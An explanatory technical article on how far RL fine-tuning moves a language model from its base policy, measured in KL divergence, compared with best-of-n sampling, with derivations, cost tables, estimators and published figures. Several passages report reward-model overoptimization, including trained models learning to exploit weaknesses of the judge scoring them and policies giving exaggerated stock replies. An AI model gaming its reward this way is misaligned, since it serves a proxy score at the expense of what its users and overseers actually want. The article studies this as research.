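# How far reinforcement-learning fine-tuning moves a language model, and how far sampling can move it

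## The two ways of optimizing a model's answers, and the distance between them

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and best-of-n sampling are two ways to get higher-scoring answers from a language model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until high-scoring answers become common. Best-of-n draws n answers from the unchanged model, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Both methods replace the model's original distribution of answers with a new one. Researchers usually measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a quantity from information theory. Fine-tuning can produce a KL divergence that best-of-n would need trillions of draws to match.

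### The base policy and the score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in it. So for a fixed prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and the base policy is the distribution before the optimization in question.

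The model from which distance is measured varies from study to study. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a pretrained model that had only learned to predict web text (for some tasks they first trained it further on books). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual reference point today is an instruction-tuned model, one that has learned from examples to answer requests. Distance from an instruction-tuned model is a poor guide to distance from the pretrained model underneath it.

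Nobody has a formula for how good a summary is, so Ziegler and colleagues showed people four candidate texts, asked them to pick the best, and trained a second network to predict the choice. This network, called a reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which serves as the score. RL fine-tuning against this kind of reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

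The reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Researchers can check it against a second, more trusted score, the gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Overoptimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward starts to fall. In mathematics, a checker can replace the reward model. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, gives 1 for a final answer that matches the known solution and −1 for anything else.

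### KL divergence and the nat

Take a prompt with just two possible responses, a good one and a bad one. The base policy gives the good one 1% of the time. After some optimization, the new policy gives it half the time. The density ratio of a response is its new probability divided by its base probability, so the good response has a ratio of 50 and the bad one a ratio of about 0.505. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, over responses drawn from the new policy:

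KL(new ‖ base) = 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99) ≈ 1.96 − 0.34 ≈ 1.61 nats

With more than two responses the recipe is the same:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where π is the new policy, π₀ the base policy, and the sum runs over every response y that the model could write. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, define it this way, over whole strings, and note that for models that answer prompts researchers report the average over a set of prompts. The log ratio of a single response can be negative, as it is for the bad response above. The average over all of them never is.

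A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in probability. If the base model gives the good response 1% of the time, a policy that always gives it is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the base. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and thirty nats to a factor of about 10¹³.

Suppose someone samples from the base policy until a response falls in some acceptable set, and keeps that response. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that the resulting distribution's KL divergence from the base policy is the negative log of the set's probability under the base policy. The average number of draws is one over that probability, or e raised to the divergence, so an average of 100 draws corresponds to about 4.6 nats.

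KL divergence changes when the two policies swap places, so it is not strictly a distance. In the example, the divergence of the new policy relative to the base is 1.61 nats, but that of the base relative to the new policy is 0.64. RL fine-tuning conventionally uses the new policy relative to the base. Lambert explains that the divergence in this direction is large when the new policy gives high probability to responses that were very unlikely under the base policy. Dropping a common response increases the divergence much less. For the policy that never gives the bad response, the divergence is only 4.6 nats in this direction but infinite in the other.

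### From tokens to whole responses

Some researchers quote KL divergence per token and some per response, and the two figures can differ by a factor of hundreds. The chain rule connects them:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = expected value, over responses written by π, of Σₜ KL(π(next token | text so far) ‖ π₀(next token | text so far))

The sequence-level divergence is the expected sum of the token-level divergences. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) proves this for responses of fixed length. The probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the log ratio is a sum over tokens. At each position, the probabilities of everything that could be written afterwards add up to one and drop out. This leaves the divergence between the two next-token distributions at that position, weighted by how often π writes the text before it. The same argument covers responses of varying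 length if the end of the response counts as a token, as it does in Amini and colleagues' work.

Small per-token shifts therefore add up quickly. At 0.1 nats per token, the tokens a new policy picks are typically only about 10% more likely than they were under the base policy, which is hard to notice when comparing the two token by token. Over a 300-token response, that comes to 30 nats. The average is taken over text the new policy writes, so two models could assign almost identical probabilities to the base model's text and still be far apart, if the new policy's early tokens lead to passages where their probabilities differ.

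### Fine-tuning with and without a penalty for moving

In RL fine-tuning, the model writes responses to many prompts, and the reward model or checker scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable, and the adjusted model writes a new batch. Ziegler and colleagues ran this process for two million responses.

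*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that when reward is the only objective, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few that tie for first place. Korbak and colleagues stress that this is true even of a perfect reward, because any probability on a lower-scoring answer reduces the expected reward. If the highest-scoring response is 50 tokens long and the base policy gave each token a probability of about e⁻², a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of about 100 nats from the base policy. Much of that divergence may come from choosing one exact wording among many equally good ones. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but Korbak and colleagues list several earlier studies in which maximizing reward made text less fluent and less varied.

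The standard remedy is to penalize distance from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted β·ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward of each response, which on average subtracts β times the KL divergence. They used the penalty to keep the policy varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model had been trained. In their style tasks, the human judges rated only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

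β is a price, though, and it doesn't fix how far the policy will go. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could finish at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β as training went along, raising it when the policy was beyond a target distance and lowering it when the policy fell short.

Papers now disagree about whether to penalize this divergence at all. DAPO drops the penalty, arguing that a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it and reports steadier training, arguing that the case for removal mostly concerns pretrained models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. But it also periodically resets the reference point to a recent copy of the model being trained. After a reset, the logged divergence is the distance from that copy,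 so it can be small even when the model is far from where it began.

The penalty also doesn't reliably provide the protection people want from it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with the default of no penalty learned to exploit the weaknesses of the judge that scored them. Models trained with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 did about the same, according to a stronger judge. Gao and colleagues also set the penalty to zero in most of their RL runs, but their algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), still limits how far each update can move the policy from a *recent* version of itself, which indirectly slows its drift from the original.

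### The tilted policy

With the penalty in place, the best possible policy has a simple form. It is the base policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted policy. The reason takes one line, and Korbak and colleagues, Lambert and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) all give versions of it: reward minus β times KL(π ‖ π₀) equals β ln Z minus β times KL(π ‖ π*), and since the first term is constant and a divergence is never below zero, the maximum comes exactly when π = π*. It follows that no policy at the same KL divergence from the base earns more expected reward. If one did, it would beat the optimum.

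In the two-response example, suppose the good response has a reward of 1, the bad one has a reward of 0, and β is about 0.218. The factor exp(1/β) is then 99, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into even odds, so the tilted policy is the half-and-half policy from before. Its average reward of 0.5 minus a penalty of 0.351 gives a score of 0.149, compared with 0.01 for the base policy. Always giving the good response has a reward of 1 but a penalty slightly above 1, so it scores just below zero. With a small enough β, it would score higher than the base policy.

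The tilted policy is an ideal that a trained network may not reach. Korbak and colleagues warn that there may be no setting of the weights that produces it exactly. They read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, training is one way to approximate the updated distribution, and drawing samples from the unchanged model and filtering them is another.

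### Best-of-n, and a gap of ten trillion samples

Best-of-n is the simplest sampling method. It needs no training run, only n generated responses for each prompt and a scorer to pick the best one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. In OpenAI's WebGPT project, where a model answered questions by browsing the web, picking the best of 64 answers beat the RL-trained model, though OpenAI points out that the model could also visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

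Best-of-n is also a policy, and it has a KL divergence from the base policy because it returns some responses more often than the base policy does. In the two-response example, picking the best of 69 draws with a perfect scorer gives a good response almost exactly half the time, which is the same policy as the tilt above, at the same 1.61 nats. Most responses in that example tie on score. When none tie, the divergence is a little under ln n, so it grows slowly as n increases, which limits how far sampling can move the model. OpenAI wrote in April 2022 that in tasks such as summarization, its RL runs typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline, and that best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

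In December of that year, the commenter LawrenceC wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that RL finds sentences 30 or more nats from the base distribution "all the time", while nobody will ever run best-of-exp(30), which requires about 10¹³ samples. At a thousand responses a second, generating them would take about 340 years for a single prompt.

He spoke loosely of sentences with a cross entropy of 30 nats, which literally means that the base policy gives them a probability of e⁻³⁰. Ordinary sentences are that improbable because there are so many of them. A sentence of twenty tokens at two nats each comes to 40 nats. His point holds when the 30 nats are a density ratio or a KL divergence, because the new policy then often writes sentences that the base policy almost never writes.

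LawrenceC made the remark as a concession during the thread's argument about safety. He had just pointed out that a language model gives no token a probability of exactly zero, so sampling could in principle find anything that RL finds. He cited the 30 nats to explain why this hardly matters in practice, then added that best-of-exp(30) isn't clearly safe either. Another participant replied that 30 nats of training might still do worse than exp(30) samples, because training could arrive at a different kind of high-scoring answer.

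That exchange raises three separate questions. The first is how large the gap is. "All the time" is an impression, and a measured figure would depend on the base policy, the prompts, the length of the responses and whether the count is per token or per response. The second is whether sampling can replace fine-tuning. That depends on how much reward each method gains per nat, and OpenAI had already cautioned that "not all nats are equal". The third is whether staying within the range sampling could reach makes a system safer, or whether sampling has looked safe only because nobody has the compute to do enough of it.

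## Working out how far a sampling budget reaches

Best-of-n's distance from the base policy depends almost entirely on n, and not on the model, the prompt or the scorer, as long as no two responses tie on score and no single response is very likely. The distance for any sampling budget can therefore be worked out with a few lines of algebra. Even with a million samples per prompt, it is at most about 13 nats.

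### The highest of n percentiles

Each response has a percentile v between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base policy's output that scores no higher. The percentile of a single draw from the base policy is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Best-of-n draws n responses and returns the one with the highest percentile.

All n draws fall at or below percentile v with probability vⁿ, so the highest percentile among them has density n·vⁿ⁻¹. The base policy's density is 1 everywhere, so n·vⁿ⁻¹ is also the density ratio. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same expression. With n = 4, the very best responses become four times as likely as under the base policy, and a median response becomes half as likely.

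KL divergence is the average log of this ratio, over responses that best-of-n returns:

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln v)

For a uniform v, the quantity −ln v follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The highest v has the smallest −ln v, and the smallest of n independent exponential draws has a mean of 1/n. So the average of ln v is −1/n, and

KL(best-of-n ‖ base) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

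How far the policy moves does not depend on how good the scorer is. A scorer that ranked responses by a fixed but meaningless rule would move it exactly as far as a good one.

### What the nats cost

The table shows the formula's results for a range of budgets. The prices are for 500-token answers at an illustrative $1 per million tokens, treating scoring as free.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Cost per prompt |
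|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | $0.002 |
| 16 | 1.84 | $0.008 |
| 64 | 3.17 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | $0.50 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | $500 |
| 1.3 × 10⁹ | 20 | $660,000 |
| 2.9 × 10¹³ | 30 | $15 billion |

The row for 60,000 samples agrees with OpenAI's estimate of what best-of-n would need to match a typical RL run.

For large n, the fraction (n − 1)/n is practically 1, so the divergence is ln n − 1 and reaching a given divergence takes e^(KL + 1) samples. Reaching 30 nats therefore takes 2.9 × 10¹³ samples, while LawrenceC's best-of-exp(30) uses 1.07 × 10¹³ and would reach only 29 nats. That difference, a factor of e, is small on the scale of this table. The divergence is one nat less than ln n because best-of-n does not sample evenly from the top 1/n of the base policy's output. Its winner comes from that top 1/n only about 63% of the time, and otherwise from somewhere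 lower.

The first thousand samples give 5.9 nats and cost 50 cents per prompt. A million samples cost a thousand times as much and add 6.9 nats. Cheaper tokens extend the reach only slightly, because a tenfold fall in price pays for ten times as many samples, which add ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. For 30 nats to cost 50 cents per prompt, the price would have to fall by a factor of 29 billion.

### The formula is only an upper bound

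For years, researchers treated the formula as exact, including Stiennon and colleagues in their summarization paper and Gao and colleagues in their overoptimization paper. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be far smaller.

The derivation above treats every percentile as a separate response, but a response with a base probability of 0.2 takes up a fifth of the range, say from a = 0.5 to b = 0.7. Best-of-n returns it with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so its density ratio is (bⁿ − aⁿ)/(b − a), which is the average of n·vⁿ⁻¹ over the interval. Each stretch of the range contributes x ln x times its width to the divergence, where x is the density ratio there. Because x ln x is convex, its value at the average ratio is at most its average over the interval, so each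 response contributes at most what the formula assumes. Beirami and colleagues show that the shortfall for each response is a KL divergence multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the better output, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the base. The true divergence never exceeds that limit, but the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing. In the opening section's example, where the good response had a base probability of 1%, best-of-69 was 1.61 nats from the base, while the formula gives 3.25.

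The error is negligible when repeats are rare. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition easily. If the most likely 500-token answer has a probability of e⁻⁴⁰, which works out to only 0.08 nats per token, the formula is off by less than 0.00001 nats at a million samples. But when n is much larger than one over the base probability of the top-scoring response, the error grows without limit.

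In practice, the formula fails on short factual answers. Beirami and colleagues tested it on an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. For prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", which leave the model little choice of answer, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples.

Tied scores have the same effect. Suppose a checker marks mathematics answers right or wrong, best-of-n chooses at random among the right ones, and the base policy solves a given problem a quarter of the time. The best-of-n policy then stays within ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats of the base, however large n is. The formula gives 5.9 nats for a thousand samples, more than four times that limit. For a system like DAPO, which scores answers this way, the table above therefore gives very little information about how far sampling would move the model.

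Where the formula is loose, Beirami and colleagues suggest an estimator that needs only n and ε, the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned:

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

For two equally likely outputs and n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, the formula gives 0.64, and the true value is 0.46. The estimate never exceeds the formula's value. Its average also appears never to fall below the true value. This held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests, but nobody has proved it.

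All these errors overstate the KL divergence, so the table shows the furthest that best-of-n could move the model. Published plots of reward against KL divergence that use the formula therefore make best-of-n look less efficient per nat than it is.

### Why other kinds of selection are expensive too

As with best-of-n, the average number of draws grows exponentially with the divergence under the opening section's rule of drawing until a response has some wanted property. Beirami and colleagues call this rule rewind-and-repeat. If the property has probability p under the base policy, the rule makes every response with the property 1/p times as likely as before. The divergence is therefore exactly ln(1/p) nats, and reaching it takes 1/p draws on average.

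Rewind-and-repeat, which draws responses until one is good enough, moves the policy slightly further than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. Waiting for a response from the top 1% takes 100 draws on average and moves the policy 4.6 nats, against 3.6 for best-of-100. The result beats a fresh response from the base policy 99.5% of the time, against 99.0% for best-of-100. But best-of-n wins more often at the same divergence, since rewind-and-repeat wins only 98.7% of the time at 3.6 nats.

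No method at all, including fine-tuning, can make the property certain for fewer than ln(1/p) nats. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models to solve mathematics problems, derives a more general minimum. If a policy raises the probability of some event from α to η, then

KL(new ‖ base) ≥ η ln(η/α) + (1 − η) ln[(1 − η)/(1 − α)]

The right-hand side is the divergence between two policies that differ only in how often the event happens. Grouping responses by whether the event happens can only hide differences between policies, so the full divergence is at least this large. If the base policy produces the event once in a million responses, making it certain requires a divergence of at least 13.8 nats. Making it happen half the time can take as little as 6.2 nats.

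Matching a policy by sampling from the base model takes at least exp(KL) draws, where KL is the policy's divergence from the base in nats, and it can take many more. For example, best-of-n needs about 693,000 draws to produce a one-in-a-million response half the time, but the resulting policy is only 6.2 nats from the base, and e^6.2 is about 500. The minimum holds for any rule that picks one of n whole responses, because n draws include a given response with probability at most n times its base probability. This keeps the divergence at or below ln n.

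Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, asked how many draws someone needs to pick one whose distribution is close to a given target. They measured closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. About exp(KL/ε) draws, up to logarithmic factors, are always enough to get within ε of the target, and for the worst targets a much smaller number is not enough. When ε is small, dividing by it makes the exponent far larger than the KL alone. The worst targets resemble the one-in-a-million example, in that they mostly produce ordinary outputs but sometimes produce something extremely rare.

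The log density ratio tends to vary less, relative to its average, for long responses, because it is a sum over many tokens whose fluctuations partly cancel. A closely related problem is importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution using draws from another, weighting each draw by its density ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, provided the log density ratio usually stays near its average.

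In one of their examples, the base is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The divergence is 36.8 nats, which corresponds to about 10¹⁶ samples. The log ratio typically varies by about 6.6 nats from one run of flips to the next, so this estimate is uncertain by a factor of several hundred in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives an exact condition for sample sizes within this range.

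For anyone who can only sample and score whole answers, a better selection rule than best-of-n can do little to improve the win rate, meaning how often the chosen answers beat the base policy's. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, considered every method that draws responses from the base policy, scores them and returns one. They constructed cases in which the scorer is perfect and the target policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the base policy does. Even then, any such method needs roughly M draws to come close to the target's win rate. Best-of-n, with n chosen well, matches this limit up to a logarithmic factor.

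### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, n, and always picks the response with the highest reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that draws n responses and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward. As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. With a very large β, the choice is almost uniform, which leaves the base policy nearly unchanged. As n grows with β fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted policy for that β, which is also the target of KL-penalized fine-tuning.

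For rewards between 0 and R, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that

KL(soft best-of-n ‖ base) ≤ ln[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β))]

As β approaches zero, the bound becomes ln n, about one nat looser than the best-of-n formula. As n grows with β fixed, it levels off at R/β. The bound accounts for the range of the rewards but not for how common the high-scoring responses are, so it can be loose. In the opening section's two-response example, where β was about 0.218, the tilted policy was 1.61 nats from the base, but the bound is 3.7 nats at n = 64 and rises toward 4.6 as n grows.

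Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, closed most of this gap. They proved that soft best-of-n is never further from the base policy than the tilted policy it approximates is, so in the example it can't exceed 1.61 nats at any n. They also gave a bound that can be estimated from samples. It is ln n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities (a measure of how evenly the choice is spread), averaged over batches of n draws. This bound is never looser than the one from Aminian and colleagues, and it exceeds the tilted policy's divergence by at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats. A numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15 nats. In tests on small artificial distributions, 16 batches were enough for a reliable bound.

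Soft best-of-n makes the distance from the base model easier to control, but it doesn't let the same number of samples reach further. Verdun and colleagues measured how far it is from its target, the tilted policy, using the divergence of the tilted policy relative to soft best-of-n. For rewards between 0 and 1, this divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, so the bound grows roughly exponentially in 1/β when β is small. With β at 0.218, a hundred samples bring the bound below 0.25 nats. With β at 1/30, where the tilted policy can be up to 30 nats from the base model, the bound doesn't fall below 1 nat until n reaches about 2.7 × 10¹².

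These limits all apply to choosing among whole answers. If a scorer can judge partial answers, we can instead pick the best of n continuations block by block. Beirami and colleagues show that the upper bound is then the best-of-n formula times the number of blocks. With n = 64, ten 50-token blocks could reach as far as 32 nats, and would require generating no more text than 64 full answers.

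## Measuring how far a fine-tuned model has moved

For best-of-n, a formula based on the number of samples gives an upper limit on the distance from the base policy. No such formula exists for a fine-tuned model, so the only way to find its distance is to sample from it. Published figures range from 6 nats, for a model that continues stories by 24 tokens, to 250 nats, for a summarizer that researchers deliberately trained too far.

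### From samples to nats

*Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training gives the calculation in a few lines of code. The tuned model writes a response, and the code records the log-probability that the tuned and base models each assign to every token. Summing over the tokens and subtracting the base model's total from the tuned model's gives the log density ratio of the response. The average of this log ratio over many prompts and responses estimates the sequence-level KL divergence.

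The responses have to come from the tuned model. With text from the base model, the same code would estimate the divergence of the base relative to the tuned model, with the sign reversed. The sum should leave out the prompt's tokens but include the token that ends the response. Cutting responses off at a length limit lowers the result, because the sum then omits everything after the cut. Scoring both models with the same software is safest, because programs built for fast generation and programs built for training can give the same token slightly different probabilities. Lambert lists this mismatch among the numerical problems of current training runs.

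A few hundred responses are usually enough to estimate the divergence. Suppose it is 0.02 nats per token and the log ratios of individual tokens roughly follow a normal distribution. Their standard deviation is then 0.2, ten times their mean, so a single token gives almost no information about the divergence. If the log ratios are independent, their total over a 1,500-token response averages 30 nats with a standard deviation of about 8, and averaging over a hundred responses brings the standard error below 1 nat.

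### Three estimators and their variance

Training code often needs an estimate from one token at a time, where the noise matters more. Lambert mentions three estimators, k1, k2 and k3, from a 2020 note by John Schulman. If ℓ is the log density ratio of a sampled token, ln(π/π₀), they are

k1 = ℓ

k2 = ℓ²/2

k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

k1 is the plain log ratio from the procedure above. It is right on average, but noisy and often negative. k2 is never negative and comes close to the right average when the two models differ only slightly, but it is biased. k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to the plain log ratio. Since e^(−ℓ) is the base probability divided by the new one, its average over the new policy's tokens is 1, and the added term averages zero. So k3 is right on average and never negative. At 0.02 nats per token, its standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with 0.2 for k1.

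The advantage disappears when a token's probability changes a lot. For example, if the tuned model gives 99.9% to a token that the base model gave 0.1%, and one alternative token takes the rest in each model, the true divergence is 6.9 nats. k1 gives 6.9 in 999 draws out of 1,000, while k2 gives 23.9 in every draw. k3 gives 5.9 in those 999 draws and 991 in the remaining one, so its average over a batch without the rare draw is one nat too low.

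For the same reason, k2 and k3 only make sense token by token. If they were applied to the log ratio of a whole response 30 nats from the base, k2 would give about 480 instead of 30, and k3 would almost always be 1 nat too low.

Amini and colleagues recommend a steadier method, which computes the exact divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at each position of the sampled response and adds up the results. This removes the noise that comes from the random choice of token at each step. It takes more memory because it needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position.

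### Choices that change the answer

The measured distance depends heavily on the reference model, which some training runs change as they go. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a version of RLHF in which each round penalizes the distance from the previous round's policy, which effectively weakens the penalty. The KL divergences of the individual rounds don't add up to the total divergence. In their analysis of repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues assumed that the square roots of the divergences add up. On that assumption, three rounds of 10 nats each end 90 nats from the start.

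Sampling at a temperature below 1 also moves a model away from the base policy, because it makes likely tokens even more likely. If a base model is split 70–30 between two tokens, a temperature of 0.5 makes the split 84–16, a divergence of 0.057 nats. With one such choice in every ten tokens, a 1,500-token response would be 8.5 nats from the base without any training. Ziegler and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and built the same temperature into their reference model, so their figures exclude this effect.

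Truncated sampling can make the KL divergence infinite. *DAPO* evaluates its model with top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If both models use such a cutoff, the tuned model can pick a token to which the base model's cutoff gives zero probability. Sampling at temperature 1 without a cutoff avoids this and measures the change in the model itself. A figure for a deployed system should use that system's sampling settings and be reported with them.

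The largest errors come from confusing KL per token with KL per response. Training dashboards often show KL per token, and a seemingly negligible 0.02 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over 1,500 tokens and about 410 over 20,480 tokens, the maximum response length in DAPO. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that penalizing each token's divergence is equivalent to penalizing the whole response's divergence only if the algorithm doesn't discount later tokens.

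Multiplying the per-token average by the average response length gives the average total per response only if the dashboard pools all tokens before averaging. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.10 nats each and another has 1,900 tokens at 0.01. Their totals are 10 and 19 nats, so the average is 14.5 nats per response. Pooling the tokens gives 0.0145 nats per token, and multiplying by the average length of 1,000 gives the correct 14.5. But if the dashboard first averages within each response, it shows 0.055, and the same multiplication gives 55 nats.

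The measured divergence can differ several-fold depending on the choice of prompts. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics with RL. They measured a divergence of 0.084 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 0.019 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

An average can also hide a few prompts on which the model has changed completely. If 95 prompts are at 5 nats and 5 are at 505, the mean is 30 nats. Something like this may have happened in early work at Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes policies that gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user sounded unhappy. An average over mostly ordinary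 prompts could easily miss that, so it helps to report the highest percentiles too and to read the responses to the prompts in them.

### Do trained models really end up tens of nats away?

The table collects published figures. Most of the per-token values are the reported total divided by the response length, but Huan and colleagues reported a per-token value directly.

| Source | Model and task | Response length | Reference | Penalty | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (nats) |
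|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 (774M), vivid description | 24 tokens | GPT-2 after training on books | Adjusted to hold the target | 6 | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 (124M), sentiment scored by a classifier | 24 tokens | GPT-2 after training on books | Adjusted to hold the target | 8 | 0.33 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 (774M), positive sentiment | 24 tokens | GPT-2 after training on books | Adjusted to hold the target | 10 | 0.42 |
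| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | GPT-3-style model, overoptimized Reddit summaries | Under 48 tokens | Supervised summarizer | One of a range of weights | 250 | Over 5 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Models up to 52B, dialogue | Varies | Model before RL | 0.001 | Typically under 100 | – |
| Huan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | Varies | Pretrained model | Standard GRPO | 30 after about 360 tokens | 0.084 |
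| Huan and colleagues, 2025 | Qwen3-14B, IFEval | Varies | Pretrained model | Standard GRPO | 30 after about 1,580 tokens | 0.019 |

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is an RL algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Ziegler and colleagues chose their totals in advance and adjusted the penalty to reach them, so the first three rows show what they thought was safe, not where training would have gone by itself. OpenAI's estimate is in the same range, with summarization runs reaching about 10 nats before the true objective declined. "Tens of nats" is therefore too high for short texts under a working penalty.

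Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, using different penalty weights, and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with heavy optimization the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. At 250 nats over fewer than 48 tokens, a typical token is about 180 times as likely as it was before RL.

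The penalty hardly mattered for Bai and colleagues, who suspected it was unnecessary. With a weight of 0.001, a distance of 100 nats lowers the reward by 0.1 points. On their reward model's scale, a 0.1-point advantage means that people would prefer the higher-scoring response 52.5% of the time instead of 50%.

The figures from Huan and colleagues must be per token. RL raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 60.4% to 87.8%. By the inequality in the previous section, a policy that improves this much is at least 0.18 nats per response from the base model, assuming both accuracies were measured with the same sampling settings, so 0.084 can't be a whole-response figure. A rate of 0.084 nats per token is only a fifth of the rate in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task, but it adds up to 126 nats over a 1,500-token solution, compared with at most 10 nats for their story continuations.

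LawrenceC's claim that RL finds sentences 30 or more nats away "all the time" was therefore too strong for most short-text RLHF in 2022, but it fits long mathematical solutions well. A reasoning model can stay closer to its base on other kinds of prompts. At the rate measured on IFEval, a 200-token reply is only about 4 nats away. Supervised fine-tuning moved the same model much further. One version, trained on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, reached 0.372 nats per token on MATH-500 and 0.283 on IFEval.

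Other studies show how the distance changes but give few totals. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized RL runs, the divergence, reported only as curves, grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing the stage of training. Lambert shows a more recent run, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model went straight from pretraining to RL with no penalty. Over about a million responses, the reward climbed, while the divergence rose at first and then fluctuated. Brown and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with a range of penalty weights and found so much noise that a higher divergence didn't reliably go with a higher reward. Measuring how a given penalty affects the distance therefore requires runs with several random seeds.

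### Why reasoning training often drops the penalty

The original GRPO includes a KL penalty. DAPO removes it because a model learning long chains of reasoning will move far from its starting point anyway.

A penalty on the total divergence grows with the length of the response, but the reward for a correct answer doesn't. At 0.02 nats per token, the penalty on a 20,480-token response is 12.3 points with a weight of 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries of Reddit posts. In DAPO, a correct answer scores only 2 points more than a wrong one. To keep the penalty below that difference, a model would have to stay extremely close to its reference at nearly every token or write much less. With a weight of 0.001, the penalty on the same response is 0.41 points, which is well below the difference but does little to limit how far the model moves.

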